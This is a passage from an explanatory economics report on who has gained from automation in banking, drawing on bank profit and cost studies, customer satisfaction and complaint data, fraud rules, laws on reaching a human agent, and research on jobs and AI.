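They used the accounts that nearly every US commercial bank files with regulators, covering 14,095 banks in 1984 and 8,855 in 1997. For each year they estimated a formula that predicts a bank's costs from its loans and securities, its capital, the interest rates and wages in its local market, and conditions such as bad loans, income growth and state branching rules. Costs include the interest banks pay as well as wages.

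Cost productivity compares the formulas for two years while holding conditions fixed. If *f* is a year's formula and *x* is the average bank's conditions, the change from 1991 to 1997 is:

*f*₁₉₉₇(*x*₁₉₉₁) / *f*₁₉₉₁(*x*₁₉₉₁)

A result above 1 means that the same business, in the same conditions, had become more expensive. Profit productivity is the same comparison for profit, so it also counts any extra revenue. For this measure, a result above 1 is an improvement.

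On this measure, worse cost productivity raised costs by 12.5% a year. Better conditions, mainly lower interest rates, reduced them by 8.7% a year, so the average bank's real costs rose by 2.7% a year. Profit productivity improved by 13.7% or 16.5% a year, depending on whether the formula held the banks' prices or their quantities fixed. Recently merged banks had the most extreme results, with cost productivity worsening by 15.2% a year and profit productivity improving by 27% to 30%.

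Berger and Mester think that banks were offering more and better services, which raised revenue by more than costs. They mention larger branch and cash machine networks, debit and credit cards, online services and mutual funds. A bank that adds a thousand cash machines looks wasteful on costs alone, but not if customers will pay for the convenience.

Their cost figure of 12.5% a year is hard to take literally, because it implies that the same business would have cost twice as much in 1997 as in 1991. Interest made up more than half of costs, and the market rate on core deposits fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, so the formula predicted a very large fall in costs. Actual costs rose, and the method counts the whole gap between predicted and actual costs as worse productivity, including any error in the prediction. Berger's survey compares this result with the economist Kevin Stiroh's study of 661 bank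 holding companies over the same years, which allowed for fewer local conditions and found that cost productivity improved by less than 0.5% a year.

The evidence that profits improved is stronger, because it does not depend on a formula. By Berger and Mester's measure, the average bank's inflation-adjusted profit roughly doubled, from $4.9 million to $9.7 million, while its assets grew by about 60%.

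### What else could have raised profits

The table shows the same study's averages in dollars per $100 of assets, which gives a rough picture of where the money went. Revenue is approximate because it is calculated by multiplying two of the averages.

| Per $100 of assets | 1984 | 1991 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.15 | $9.49 | $8.53 |
| Costs, including interest | $9.59 | $8.02 | $6.59 |
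| Difference | $1.56 | $1.47 | $1.94 |

Between 1991 and 1997, costs fell by $1.43 and revenue by 96 cents, so banks kept 47 cents. Most of this came from falling market interest rates and had little to do with service. Banks paid savers less and collected less from borrowers, and the gap between the two widened.

The business cycle helped as well. The period starts during a credit crunch and ends in a boom, and the share of loans in trouble fell from 4.1% to 2.6%. Berger and Mester allowed for local loan problems and income growth, but their formula for each year is based on comparing banks in that year, so if a boom lifted every bank at once, much of its effect would look like higher productivity. When they split the years differently, profit productivity improved fastest in 1989–1992. Fewer bad loans cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the gap widened even though the costs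 in the table exclude loan losses.

Market power is another possible explanation, since the number of banks fell by nearly a quarter between 1991 and 1997, mostly through mergers. Berger and Mester argue against it. Most mergers joined banks from different places, so concentration in the average local market rose by less than 2%, which they estimate raised profits by only about 0.02% a year. But their test covers the prices of loans and securities, not account fees, which banks had raised in response to deregulation. Local concentration is also a poor measure of banks' power over customers who stay because moving is a nuisance.

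Researchers found no sign that banks were taking more risk. Returns became steadier and bank failures fell from more than 100 a year to single digits, although a strong economy can make risky lending look safe for several years.

A more basic limit of the study as evidence about automation is that Berger and Mester had no data on the services themselves. They infer better service from profits that the other explanations do not account for. Their profit measure includes income from loans, securities and cash but appears to leave out account fees, so it would miss much of what households paid for cash machines or online banking. The higher costs fit the case of the large bank whose online customers became more expensive to serve, but that bank seems to have earned less from them.

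Competition should remove the profit from each new technology, yet bank profits stayed high for years. Berger and Mester argue that this happened because new technologies kept arriving. In the earlier example of four banks, the first to automate earns $9.60 more per account until its rivals catch up. If another invention arrives each time they do, some bank is always ahead, and the industry's average profit stays high even though no single gain lasts. Software that scores small-business loan applications became widely available in 1995, but 37% of a sample of the largest banks still did not use it in January 1998. If this explanation is right, customers do receive the gains from each technology, but a few years late.

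### Savings that customers never see

Berger's survey separates technology that customers use, such as websites, from technology that works behind the scenes, where savings are much easier to measure. The Federal Reserve runs a system for electronic payments such as wages and mortgage instalments, and its cost per payment fell from about 96 cents in 1990 to 16 cents in 2000, in 1994 dollars. The Fed has to set its charges to recover its costs, so such savings reach the banks that use the system almost automatically. Berger's figures don't show whether the banks then passed them on to their customers.

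Small banks could buy much of the same technology as large banks. They used the Fed or larger banks to process payments, and specialist companies to run their websites. This should speed up competition, since a small bank does not need to build its own system to match a large one, but it also gives the supplier a share of the gain. Berger lists suppliers such as Intel and Microsoft among those who may benefit, along with bank customers and employees who know how to use the new systems.

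In a survey of US banks in 1993 and 1994 that covered more than 75% of the industry's assets, banks that spent more on computer equipment were not significantly more efficient, but banks that spent more on technical staff were. The survey was a single snapshot, so well-run banks may simply have hired more technicians.

Berger thought that most of the benefit of websites might go to customers. Banks that had a website or planned one generally said they needed it to stay competitive and keep customers, and did not expect extra revenue to cover the cost. Berger's judgement was an early one, since only about half of nationally chartered banks let customers make transactions online at the end of 2001.

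### The price of finance over 130 years

*Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (Philippon, 2015) compares what the US economy pays the finance industry with the amount of shares, debt and deposits the industry handles. Over 130 years, the cost was between 1.5% and 2% of those assets a year, or $1.50 to $2 for every $100 that people save and lend through banks and funds. That is roughly what it cost when clerks kept the ledgers by hand, though one might expect the price of finance as a whole to have fallen if decades of computing had made it much cheaper to provide.

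Philippon's conclusions became milder as he revised the work. An early draft, Philippon (2011), suggested that the unit cost was higher than a century before, and that growth in trading of doubtful social value had cancelled out the gains from computers. The next version put the cost at around 2%, still found an increase over the previous 30 years, and found that the quality of borrowers mattered a good deal. A thousand loans to young firms take more work than one loan of the same total to a large company, so a finance industry that serves more difficult borrowers can look less efficient when it is not.

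Philippon's measure also puts no value on convenience, so a customer who can now pay a bill at midnight, for what a daytime branch visit used to cost, appears to have gained nothing. The amount of assets rises when share prices rise, even if people in finance do no more work. The estimate also covers fund managers and traders as well as banks, so it could hide a large fall in the cost of everyday banking if other parts of finance became more expensive. Philippon's result is good evidence against the idea that computers automatically make finance cheaper, but weak evidence about the effects of cash machines or phone menus.

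### Margins, fees and returns up to 2026

US banks' returns in 2025 were close to those of 1997, although a great deal of automation came in between.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1997 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 0.69% | 0.72% | 1.13% | 1.12% | 1.20% |
| Return on equity | 6.5% | 7.1% | 11.5% | 11.2% | 11.6% |

The figures up to 1997 come from Berger and Mester. The later returns on assets come from the FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Quarterly Banking Profile Opening Statement*, and the later returns on equity from *FDIC Quarterly Banking Profile Q4 2025*, a summary of the official release by the data company Visbanking. The older figures are simple averages that count every bank equally, regardless of size. Large banks were more profitable than small ones in the 1990s, so the industry's combined return in 1997 was higher than the table suggests, and shareholders were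 probably earning no more on their money in 2025 than in 1997.

Running costs, excluding interest, seem to have fallen. Jayaratne and Strahan put them at 3.3% to 3.5% of assets in 1978–1992. Insured banks spent about $160 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 2.5% of assets at an annual rate. Profits rose by much less than the difference, so most of the fall must have benefited somebody other than shareholders or reflected a change in what banks do. Very large banks now hold more of the industry's assets, and lending to big companies takes fewer staff per dollar than running household accounts. As with the European estimate of savings from electronic payments, the fall in costs does not show who received the money.

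Banks' running costs were about 56% of their revenue in early 2026, assuming nine-tenths of their assets earned interest. This share, called the efficiency ratio, depends heavily on interest rates. The net interest margin rose from a low of 2.54% in 2021 to 3.31% in early 2026. With the 2021 margin and the same costs, the 2026 ratio would have been about 66%. A higher margin can therefore improve a bank's efficiency ratio by about ten points without any automation.

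Fees and other non-interest income make up about a third of revenue, but this includes trading, cards and wealth management. This income can also rise because competition has narrowed banks' margins. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, found that when US states opened their banking markets, stronger competition raised what banks paid for deposits and lowered their margins and profits. Banks responded by taking more risk and seeking new fee income, much as they had when deposit rates were deregulated.

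The average margin also hides the split between high-rate and low-rate banks. Kundu, Muir and Zhang (2024), in *Diverging Banking Sector*, found that high-rate banks earn money from riskier personal and business loans, while low-rate banks hold more long-term securities. The industry's margin could stay the same while savers at one group of banks did much better than those at the other.

Savings from automated service would be hard to see in any of these series. Banks' return on assets rose from 1.26% in the first quarter of 2026 to 1.37% in the second, according to the FDIC (2026). To produce that rise through savings alone, banks would have had to cut running costs by more than 5% in three months.

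| Series | How automated service could affect it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Net interest margin | Falls if banks pass savings on to savers or borrowers | Market interest rates, riskier lending |
| Fee income | Rises if banks charge for new services, falls if apps help customers avoid penalties | Trading, cards, wealth management |
| Efficiency ratio | Falls if costs drop and prices hold | Interest rates, a change in the mix of business |
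| Return on equity | Rises if shareholders keep the savings | Loan losses, the amount of capital banks hold |
| Average pay | Rises if staff share the savings | Clerks leaving and specialists joining |

### Pay and shared profits

Average pay per employee at US banks, in 1994 dollars, rose from $30,700 in 1984 to $32,500 in 1991 and $36,200 in 1997, according to Berger and Mester's data. That 18% rise was roughly a third as large as the rise in transactions handled per hour by bank staff, which grew about 49% over the same period by the government's measure.

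The 49% figure is probably too high. The measure reasonably counts cash machine transactions as output, but it leaves out the hours of staff whom banks were moving into separate service companies. The category of bank spending that includes payments to these companies grew from 14% of operating expenses in 1986 to 25% in 1994.

The rise in average bank pay did not reach tellers, whose base pay fell behind prices between 1989 and 1995. The average rose at least partly because banks were employing more professionals and fewer clerks.

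Better evidence of rent sharing comes from banks that lost their protection from competition. Black and Strahan found that average pay in banking fell after states lifted their limits on bank expansion, and that men lost far more than women. *Competition and Discrimination* (1999), an article in the Monthly Labor Review, explains the reasoning. An employer with little competition can afford to pay favoured workers more than it needs to, and competition makes this too expensive. The economists Gropper and Oswald cite earlier research by Edwards, which found that where banks had more monopoly power, interest rates were higher and banks spent more on wages, but reported profits did not rise to match. Some of what customers overpaid seems to have gone to staff.

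By a rough estimate, half of the apparent efficiency gain from deregulation was money that bank employees, mostly men, had stopped receiving. Women held 72% of commercial bank jobs in 1984. If men earned twice as much on average, pay cuts of 12% for men and 3% for women would have reduced total pay by about 7%. Berger puts pay and benefits at 15% to 23% of bank costs from 1984 to 2001. Even at 15% of 1984 costs, the cut comes to about 10 cents per $100 of assets. Jayaratne and Strahan found that statewide branching lowered operating costs by about 20 cents per $100. Much of the money cut from pay probably went to borrowers through lower loan rates.

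## Complaints, satisfaction and the right to reach a person

A bank can cut its running costs by improving customer service or by making it worse, and its accounts may look much the same either way. Evidence about service quality therefore has to come from customers, mainly through satisfaction surveys and complaints.

### Thirty years of satisfaction scores

The longest comparable US series is the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which has scored banks out of 100 since 1994. Banks began at about 74, slipped to around 70 in the late 1990s, when many were merging, and spent most of the 2000s in the mid-70s. They scored 80 in both 2024 and 2025, according to ACSI's *Fidelity and Regions Bank Score Big Among Financial Services* (2025), and 80 again in its *Press Release Finance Study 2026* (2026). Over those three decades, phone menus, websites, apps and chatbots all became common,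 and customers became slightly more satisfied.

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) probably understates the improvement for most people, because it partly measures banks against their customers' expectations. Someone who expected to queue in 1994 and now expects an instant transfer may give a much better service the same score. But the index may miss the people who lost most, because ACSI contacted customers by email, and a pensioner who cannot use her bank's app is unlikely to answer an emailed survey.

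Credit unions used to score higher than banks, but banks overtook them over several years (Bennett, 2026, *The Advantage Credit Unions Lost*). Credit unions now score 78, two points below banks. Their customers still rate them above banks for courteous staff and efficient branches, while banks do better on apps, websites and the number of branches and cash machines. If those differences explain the overall scores, customers now care more about convenience than courtesy, though the gap is small.

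Forrest Morgeson, a former research director of the index, credits generative AI with some of the recent improvement in digital service. The overall score for banks has not changed since 2024, so either the effect is small or something else has offset it.

Customers' experience when something goes wrong is a better test of automation, since machines mostly took over the easy requests. In 2026 the market research firm JD Power found that satisfaction with how national banks resolved problems had risen by 49 points in two years, to 587 out of 1,000, while at midsize banks it had fallen by 27 points, to 548. In a separate survey of national banks' customers, JD Power found that overall satisfaction rose by 12 points among people under 65 but did not change among older people, who had become less satisfied with problem-solving and advice. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that younger customers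 gained from mobile banking and older ones lost.

### Satisfied or stuck

Campbell and Frei found that online customers were more likely to stay with their bank, but could not tell whether these customers were happier or simply found it harder to leave. Buell, Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck*, tried to separate the two explanations by studying 26,924 customers of a large US bank, very likely the same "National Bank".

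The bank had phoned these customers within a day of a branch visit in 2003 and asked how satisfied they were overall, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average answer was 4.15. Buell and colleagues combined these ratings with each customer's transactions for the year, by channel, and checked who still had an account at the end of 2004. About 6% had left.

They then estimated two relationships. Let *x* be the share of a customer's transactions that she makes through one channel, such as online bill payment:

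satisfaction = *a* × *x* + other factors

chance of staying = *c* × *x* + *d* × satisfaction + other factors

The other factors include age, balances, years with the bank and the number of accounts. The channel's total effect on whether customers stay is *c* + *a* × *d*, where *a* × *d* is the part that works through satisfaction. Buell and colleagues attribute the rest, *c*, to switching costs. A customer who pays bills online has entered the details of everyone she pays, and would have to do it again at another bank.

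The table shows how many percentage points a customer's chance of staying would change if she moved all her transactions from the teller to one online channel.

| Channel | Total effect | Through satisfaction | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online bill payment | +4.8 | −0.1 | +4.9 |
| Online banking | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.9 |

Satisfaction explains none of the extra loyalty. Cash machines and phone menus, which work much the same way at every bank, did not make customers more likely to stay.

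The effects are smaller for real customers, because nobody uses bill payment for all their transactions. Only one customer in twenty used it for more than 16% of transactions, and at that share the effect is 0.8 points. For online banking, the equivalent share was 64% and the effect is 1.2 points. Both effects are noticeable but not large, given that 6% of customers leave in a year.

"Stuck" is also an inference, since Buell and colleagues had no direct measure of switching costs. A customer may go to the trouble of setting up bill payments because she already plans to stay. The survey reached only people who had just visited a branch, so it missed those who never go. The statistical model explains only about 3% of the variation in who stayed.

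The 5% of customers who relied most on a particular self-service channel were slightly more satisfied than the rest. Other customers became less satisfied the more they used a channel they didn't favour. Buell and colleagues therefore recommend that banks offer self-service without forcing it on anyone.

Loyalty is therefore weak evidence that customers gained from online banking. Britain has tried to make leaving a bank easier with its Current Account Switch Service, which automatically moves a customer's regular payments to the new bank. Switching reached a record high in November (Dhanjal, 2026, *Thousands of Brits switch to Nationwide, Barclays and NatWest*), but the 1.2 million switches completed in the year to August 2026 (Flanagan, *The most popular bank to switch to*) equalled only about 1% of the country's current accounts.

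### How to read a complaint rate

British financial firms report the complaints they receive to their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), every six months. The FCA's *Aggregate complaints data 2025 H2* (2026) shows that for current accounts, the number of complaints and the number per 1,000 accounts moved in opposite directions.

| Current accounts | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
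|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 491,172 | 492,149 |
| Complaints per 1,000 accounts | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Implied number of accounts | 129 million | 133 million |

The last row is the number of complaints divided by the complaint rate. Complaints rose by 977, but the number of accounts rose by about 4 million, so there were slightly fewer complaints per account. Because the FCA rounds its rates to one decimal place, the number of accounts could have grown by as little as 0.2% or by nearly 6%, and the rate may have barely fallen.

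The change in complaints also depends on the period chosen. Firms received 541,493 complaints about current accounts in the first half of 2025, or 4.1 per 1,000, and the total fell by 9% from that level.

Complaints per account can fall without service improving. Britain has about 55 million adults, so 133 million accounts is more than two each, and many must be nearly idle. Someone who opens a second account to collect a switching bonus and never uses it lowers the complaint rate.

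Complaint rates can also mislead when banks have different kinds of customers. TSB, a high-street bank, received 28,311 complaints about banking and credit cards in the first half of 2026, or 3.1 per 1,000 accounts (TSB, 2026). Allica Bank's *Complaints data* lists 611 in a half-year, or 16.74 per 1,000. TSB therefore had 46 times as many complaints, but Allica's rate was about five times as high. Allica lends to and holds deposits for businesses, which use their accounts far more than most households do. Neither the totals nor the rates show which bank gives better service.

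Complaints about all the products the FCA covers, including insurance and pensions, have stayed between 1.7 million and 2 million per half-year since 2021. (The FCA reports a fall of 0.4% in the second half of 2025, but its own totals show a fall of almost 5%.) Firms upheld 56% of the complaints they closed. This period leaves out most of the history of automation, but complaints did not surge during it as customers moved to apps.

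### Scandals, fees and the ombudsman

A customer who rejects her bank's answer can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. In the second half of 2025 the service received about 16,400 cases about current accounts, roughly one for every 30 complaints that firms received. Its total caseload has varied widely, but the number of current-account cases has changed little.

| Period | All new cases | Current accounts |
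|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 68,400 | 8,800 |
| April–June 2025 | 68,000 | 7,800 |
| October–December 2025 | 47,300 | 8,500 |
| January–March 2026 | 53,000 | 8,600 |
| April–June 2026 | 53,600 | 8,900 |

A single scandal caused much of the swing. Many British lenders had paid car dealers commission that buyers did not know about, which led to a large number of complaints. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27* (2026), hire purchase cases fell from 24,300 in April–June 2025 to 5,600 in the same months of 2026. Total cases fell by 21%, but cases excluding hire purchase rose by 10%.

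The cost of complaining changed as well. Claims firms, which pursue compensation in return for a share of it, now pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* (2026) reports that representatives of all kinds brought 45% of cases in April–June 2025 and 10% a year later. Credit card cases fell from 11,000 in late 2024 to 5,200 in late 2025, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026). Credit card companies are unlikely to have improved enough in a year to explain that fall.

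The ombudsman received 110,500 cases between April and September 2026, 74,900 of them about banking and credit (Professional Adviser, *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September*, 2026). It has changed its reporting periods, so these figures are not comparable with earlier half-years. It expects 273,100 cases in 2027/28 (Professional Adviser, *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28*, 2026), well above the current pace.

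### The flood in the American data

The US figures are harder to use. The CFPB received 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6,635,400 in 2025, nearly nineteen times as many. But CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports, the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. The bureau blames much of this on people and companies who use AI to file false or duplicate complaints in bulk. Credit-reporting complaints rose by 3,654% between 2019 and 2025, which implies about 155,000 in 2019. All other complaints rose about fourfold, from about 198,000 to 829,000, but almost half of those in 2025 concerned debt collection.

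Only 104,200 complaints, or 1.6%, were about checking or savings accounts. Complaints about checking accounts were 69% above their average for the previous two years. Some of that increase came early in 2025, after the bureau announced several enforcement cases. News of a case may remind people that they can complain, even if banks treat them no differently than before.

Companies nevertheless reported paying customers $59.7 million over the checking and savings complaints, 57% of the total for all products, though the bureau has not verified the amounts. One complaint in ten led to a payment, and the average payment was around $7,000.

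The CFPB does not publish a separate count of complaints about customer service at banks, but it describes people who waited a long time on the phone, were cut off and heard nothing back, or reached the wrong department and got conflicting answers. Call centres have always had these problems. In complaints about payment apps and money transfers, people also said they struggled to reach a live agent. Banks typically replied that they had found no error.

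Australia's financial complaints authority named shortcomings in customer support and pressure on household budgets as reasons for a surge in banking disputes, according to Tchetchenian (2026), in *AFCA reveals pressures behind banking and finance complaints surge*.

### When the app stops working

A failure in a bank's central systems can stop millions of people from paying at once, while a broken cash machine affects only people nearby. In March 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from nine of Britain's largest banks and building societies. Between January 2023 and February 2025 these firms had 158 outages, lasting at least 803 hours in total.

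That is about 89 hours per firm, or 0.5% of the time. A branch that opens 35 hours a week is closed 79% of the time, so even an unreliable app gives customers far more access than a branch did. But customers cannot plan around an outage as they can around a branch's hours. Barclays had an outage on 31 January 2025, payday for many people and the deadline for filing tax returns. The bank told the committee that 56% of online payments failed and that it expected to pay customers between £5 million and £7.5 million. Even the higher amount is about 0.3% of Barclays' profit in the third quarter of 2026.

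TSB's failure in 2018 was much worse. The bank moved 5.2 million customers to a new computer system in April, which locked many of them out, and service did not return to normal until December. TSB received 225,492 complaints, about 43 for every 1,000 customers, and paid £32.7 million in redress. In 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million.

In that case shareholders bore a substantial part of the cost. In ordinary outages customers probably suffer most of the harm, through missed payments and lost time, and those whose local branch has closed have nowhere else to go.

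### Who pays for online fraud

Apps and websites also let people send large sums in seconds, with no teller to ask why. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives figures from the trade association UK Finance for the first half of 2026. Losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money, rose by 22% to £316 million. Losses from unauthorised fraud, such as someone using a stolen card, fell by 2% to £343.5 million.

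*Nine in 10 Banking Scams Now Start on Mobile* (Puri, 2026) reports data from BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks. The figure in the title does not show that phones are riskier than computers. If customers do nine-tenths of their banking on phones, nine in ten scams would start there even if both were equally safe.

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. US law makes banks refund unauthorised transfers but usually leaves the loss with a customer who made the payment herself. The CFPB reports that banks often rejected fraud claims on the grounds that someone had entered the right PIN or confirmed the payment by text.

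The British rule mostly spreads fraud losses among customers. If banks refunded all authorised fraud, it would cost them about £630 million a year, or roughly £4.75 for each of 133 million accounts. In the four-bank model, banks pass on four fifths of a cost that falls on all of them, so the average account would cost £3.80 more and shareholders would pay the other 95p. A victim who loses £10,000 would almost certainly prefer this to bearing the loss alone. The rule also gives banks a reason to stop fraud, because in the same model a bank that cuts its fraud costs by more than its rivals keeps most of the difference.

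Technology and telecoms companies currently pay nothing towards the refunds. UK Finance wants them to take on stronger obligations because criminals find many victims through social media and phone calls.

Fraud now makes up much of what bank customers complain about, including half of the ombudsman's current-account cases in April–June 2026. Singapore's financial disputes centre handled 1,515 fraud and scam claims in its latest year, 18% more than the year before and 45% of its caseload (Chor, 2026, *Fraud, scam claims against S'pore financial firms rise for third year*). More than half of the claimants were 51 or older.

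### Laws on reaching a person

Several governments have considered giving customers a right to human service. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Human help for people buying financial services online | Applies from June 2026 |
| Spain | A person on request, and quick answers to calls | Law in force, with compliance due in late December 2026 |
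| United Kingdom | Duty on large banks to provide in-person service | Recommended in October 2026 |
| United States | Callers told about AI and able to ask for a person | Bill, not law |

European Directive 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that people sign at a distance, such as a loan from a website. If the company uses online tools such as a chatbot, the customer can insist on dealing with a person before signing, but afterwards only "in justified cases". The directive will therefore help someone who does not understand a loan offer more than someone whose card has stopped working. It also depends on each member state writing it into national law.

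Spain's law goes further by letting customers of large companies, and of essential services including finance, ask for a person at any point in a call. Companies should also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. The pensioners' campaign of 2022 had won only voluntary promises from the banks. There is no evidence yet on how well companies will comply with the law.

Britain's proposal concerns branches. *Access to Banking Services*, the independent review Richard Lloyd chaired for the government, found that more than three million adults regularly rely on in-person banking. It cites estimates that about 40% of consumers have lost access to a local service and that nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed, which implies almost 8% of all consumers. The review concluded that voluntary measures were not enough and recommended a legal duty on large banks, with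 trials in 2027. Lloyd acknowledged that customers ultimately pay for physical services.

US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would require companies to tell callers where an agent is and whether they are dealing with AI, and to transfer them to a person in the United States if they ask. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

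The cost of a rule that let callers reach a person at once would depend on which callers used it. In the earlier example of 1,000 callers, the phone menu failed 300. If only those 300 went straight to an agent, the bank would spend $200 more, because it already pays for an agent when 200 of them ring back. The callers would save time worth about $500, and the 100 who had given up would get help. If all 1,000 asked for a person, the bank would lose the whole $1,400 that the menu saves. A good menu would therefore make the rule cheaper, because fewer people would use it.

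The CFPB announced plans for such a rule in August 2024, under its previous leadership, but never issued one. Its web page on the 2023 chatbot report is now marked as archived. In May 2026, WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* reported a plan to cut the bureau's complaints staff by 40% from its level at the start of 2025. Some former employees and consumer advocates said the bureau seemed to be discouraging complaints.

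The bureau now tells people to dispute errors with the credit-reporting company before they complain. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) describes this and other changes meant to protect the system from abuse. These changes will probably reduce the number of complaints in 2026, whether or not banks' service improves.

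## What the banking record says about who will gain from advanced AI

Jamie Dimon expects customers to be the ultimate beneficiaries of AI. Others expect workers to gain through new kinds of jobs, or expect most of the money to stay with either the companies that use AI or those that sell it. Fifty years of automation in banking provide evidence on each of these predictions, but that evidence becomes less useful as AI gets closer to doing everything people can do.

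### Customers and competition

Research on the wider economy supports Dimon. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create, and everyone else shares the rest. He used data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and counted only profits above a normal return on investment. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the value at first, and that their share then shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up. If an invention is worth $100 a year to society, the innovator earns an extra $7 in the first year, about $2.30 five years later and 75 cents after ten.

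Banks' profits fit this pattern fairly well. Their return on assets was about the same in 2025 as in 1997, despite the automation in between, and most of the savings from branching deregulation seem to have gone to borrowers.

But Nordhaus's estimate groups together everyone other than the innovator, and in banking the gains within that group were very uneven. Spanish customers who moved online got better rates than those who stayed at the counter, and American savers who moved to a high-yield account in 2026 earned more than ten times the average savings rate. Dimon's claim could therefore be true of customers as a whole but not of the typical customer.

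With AI, the supplier as well as the bank can keep a saving before it reaches customers. A bank can compare AI suppliers and switch between them without its customers noticing, so suppliers have to compete for its business. But most of its depositors never compare banks. Competition may therefore quickly lower the price banks pay for AI while putting much less pressure on what they charge the public.

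### New jobs for displaced workers

When Vice President Vance answered a question about AI by pointing to the number of bank tellers, he was relying on the idea that automation creates enough new work to replace what it destroys. Acemoglu and Restrepo set out when this is true in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They start from the total amount that employers pay workers:

total pay = value added × labour's share of it

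Automation reduces labour's share because machines take over tasks from people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It can also raise value added by making production cheaper, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines raise labour's share again (the reinstatement effect).

Their estimates for the US private sector suggest that new tasks once kept pace with automation but no longer do.

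| Average yearly change, per head of population | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect on total pay | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect on total pay | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity effect on total pay | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Growth in total pay | +2.5% | +1.33% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain. If companies gained market power and kept more of their revenue as profit, labour's share would also fall, and this method would count the fall as automation.

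Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that mediocre technologies, which they call "so-so", are the ones to worry about. Suppose a call centre handles 1,000 calls at $5 each, all of it agents' pay, and a machine takes over half of them. The agents lose $2,500 in pay whatever the machine costs. If a machine call costs $4.50, the total cost falls by only $250. If it costs $1, the total cost falls by $2,000, which customers or shareholders can spend on other things, creating work for other people.

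Acemoglu and Restrepo give automated customer service as an example of a so-so technology because people generally consider it low-quality, but they offer no measurement. By the cost ratios Campbell and Frei used, a phone menu looks good, since a menu transaction costs about a fifth as much as a call to an agent. It looks mediocre only after counting the callers who gave up or had to call back.

New tasks appeared in banking, but the jobs built around them, such as "universal banker", paid less than initially expected and often went to people other than the displaced tellers.

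Generative AI may also be making it harder for young people to enter the jobs exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount has not clearly fallen. According to Head Topics (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

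Bank tellers' experience suggests why the harm might appear among young people first. Banks usually cut tellers by not replacing those who left, which spared existing staff but reduced openings for newcomers. The same could happen in occupations where AI helps beginners most. In the software company call centre Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, the least experienced agents became about 30% more productive with AI, so an employer could handle the same work with fewer recruits. This finding is consistent with the Stanford result but does not establish its cause, because the two studies cover different employers and hiring of young people also fell for other reasons.

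*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that controlled studies show that AI makes people better at particular tasks, but not that employers will pay them more for it. The banking evidence fits this caution. Most of the clear examples of banks sharing profits with staff come from a period when regulation protected banks from competition, and men received most of the money.

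### Companies that use AI

Klarna and Barclays both presented automation to investors as a source of higher profit. In banking generally, automation has raised profits for whichever bank moved first, but only until its rivals caught up, as in the four-bank example.

AI could shorten the advantage because the banks buy from the same few suppliers, so none of them has a model that its rivals cannot get. But rivals may need years to copy a bank's own reorganisation, such as cleaner customer records or better-designed branches. AI could instead prolong the advantage if better models keep arriving and the same well-organised banks are always quickest to use them. Berger and Mester gave a similar explanation for the high bank profits of the 1990s.

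Customers would also lose out if AI helped large companies drive out small ones. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites research by Babina and colleagues, who found that US firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The gains went mainly to larger firms, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated.

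The four-bank model shows how much this could matter. Suppose nobody would pay more than $200 a year for an account, and each account costs a bank $100 to serve. With four banks, the price is $120. If all four save $12 per account, the price falls to $110.40. But if only two banks survive, the price rises to about $125 even though both have the cheaper technology, so customers would pay about $5 more than before automation.

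Past bank mergers did little to reduce local competition because most joined banks from different places. Online services don't have local markets, so a merger between two national providers would remove a competitor everywhere at once.

### Companies that sell AI

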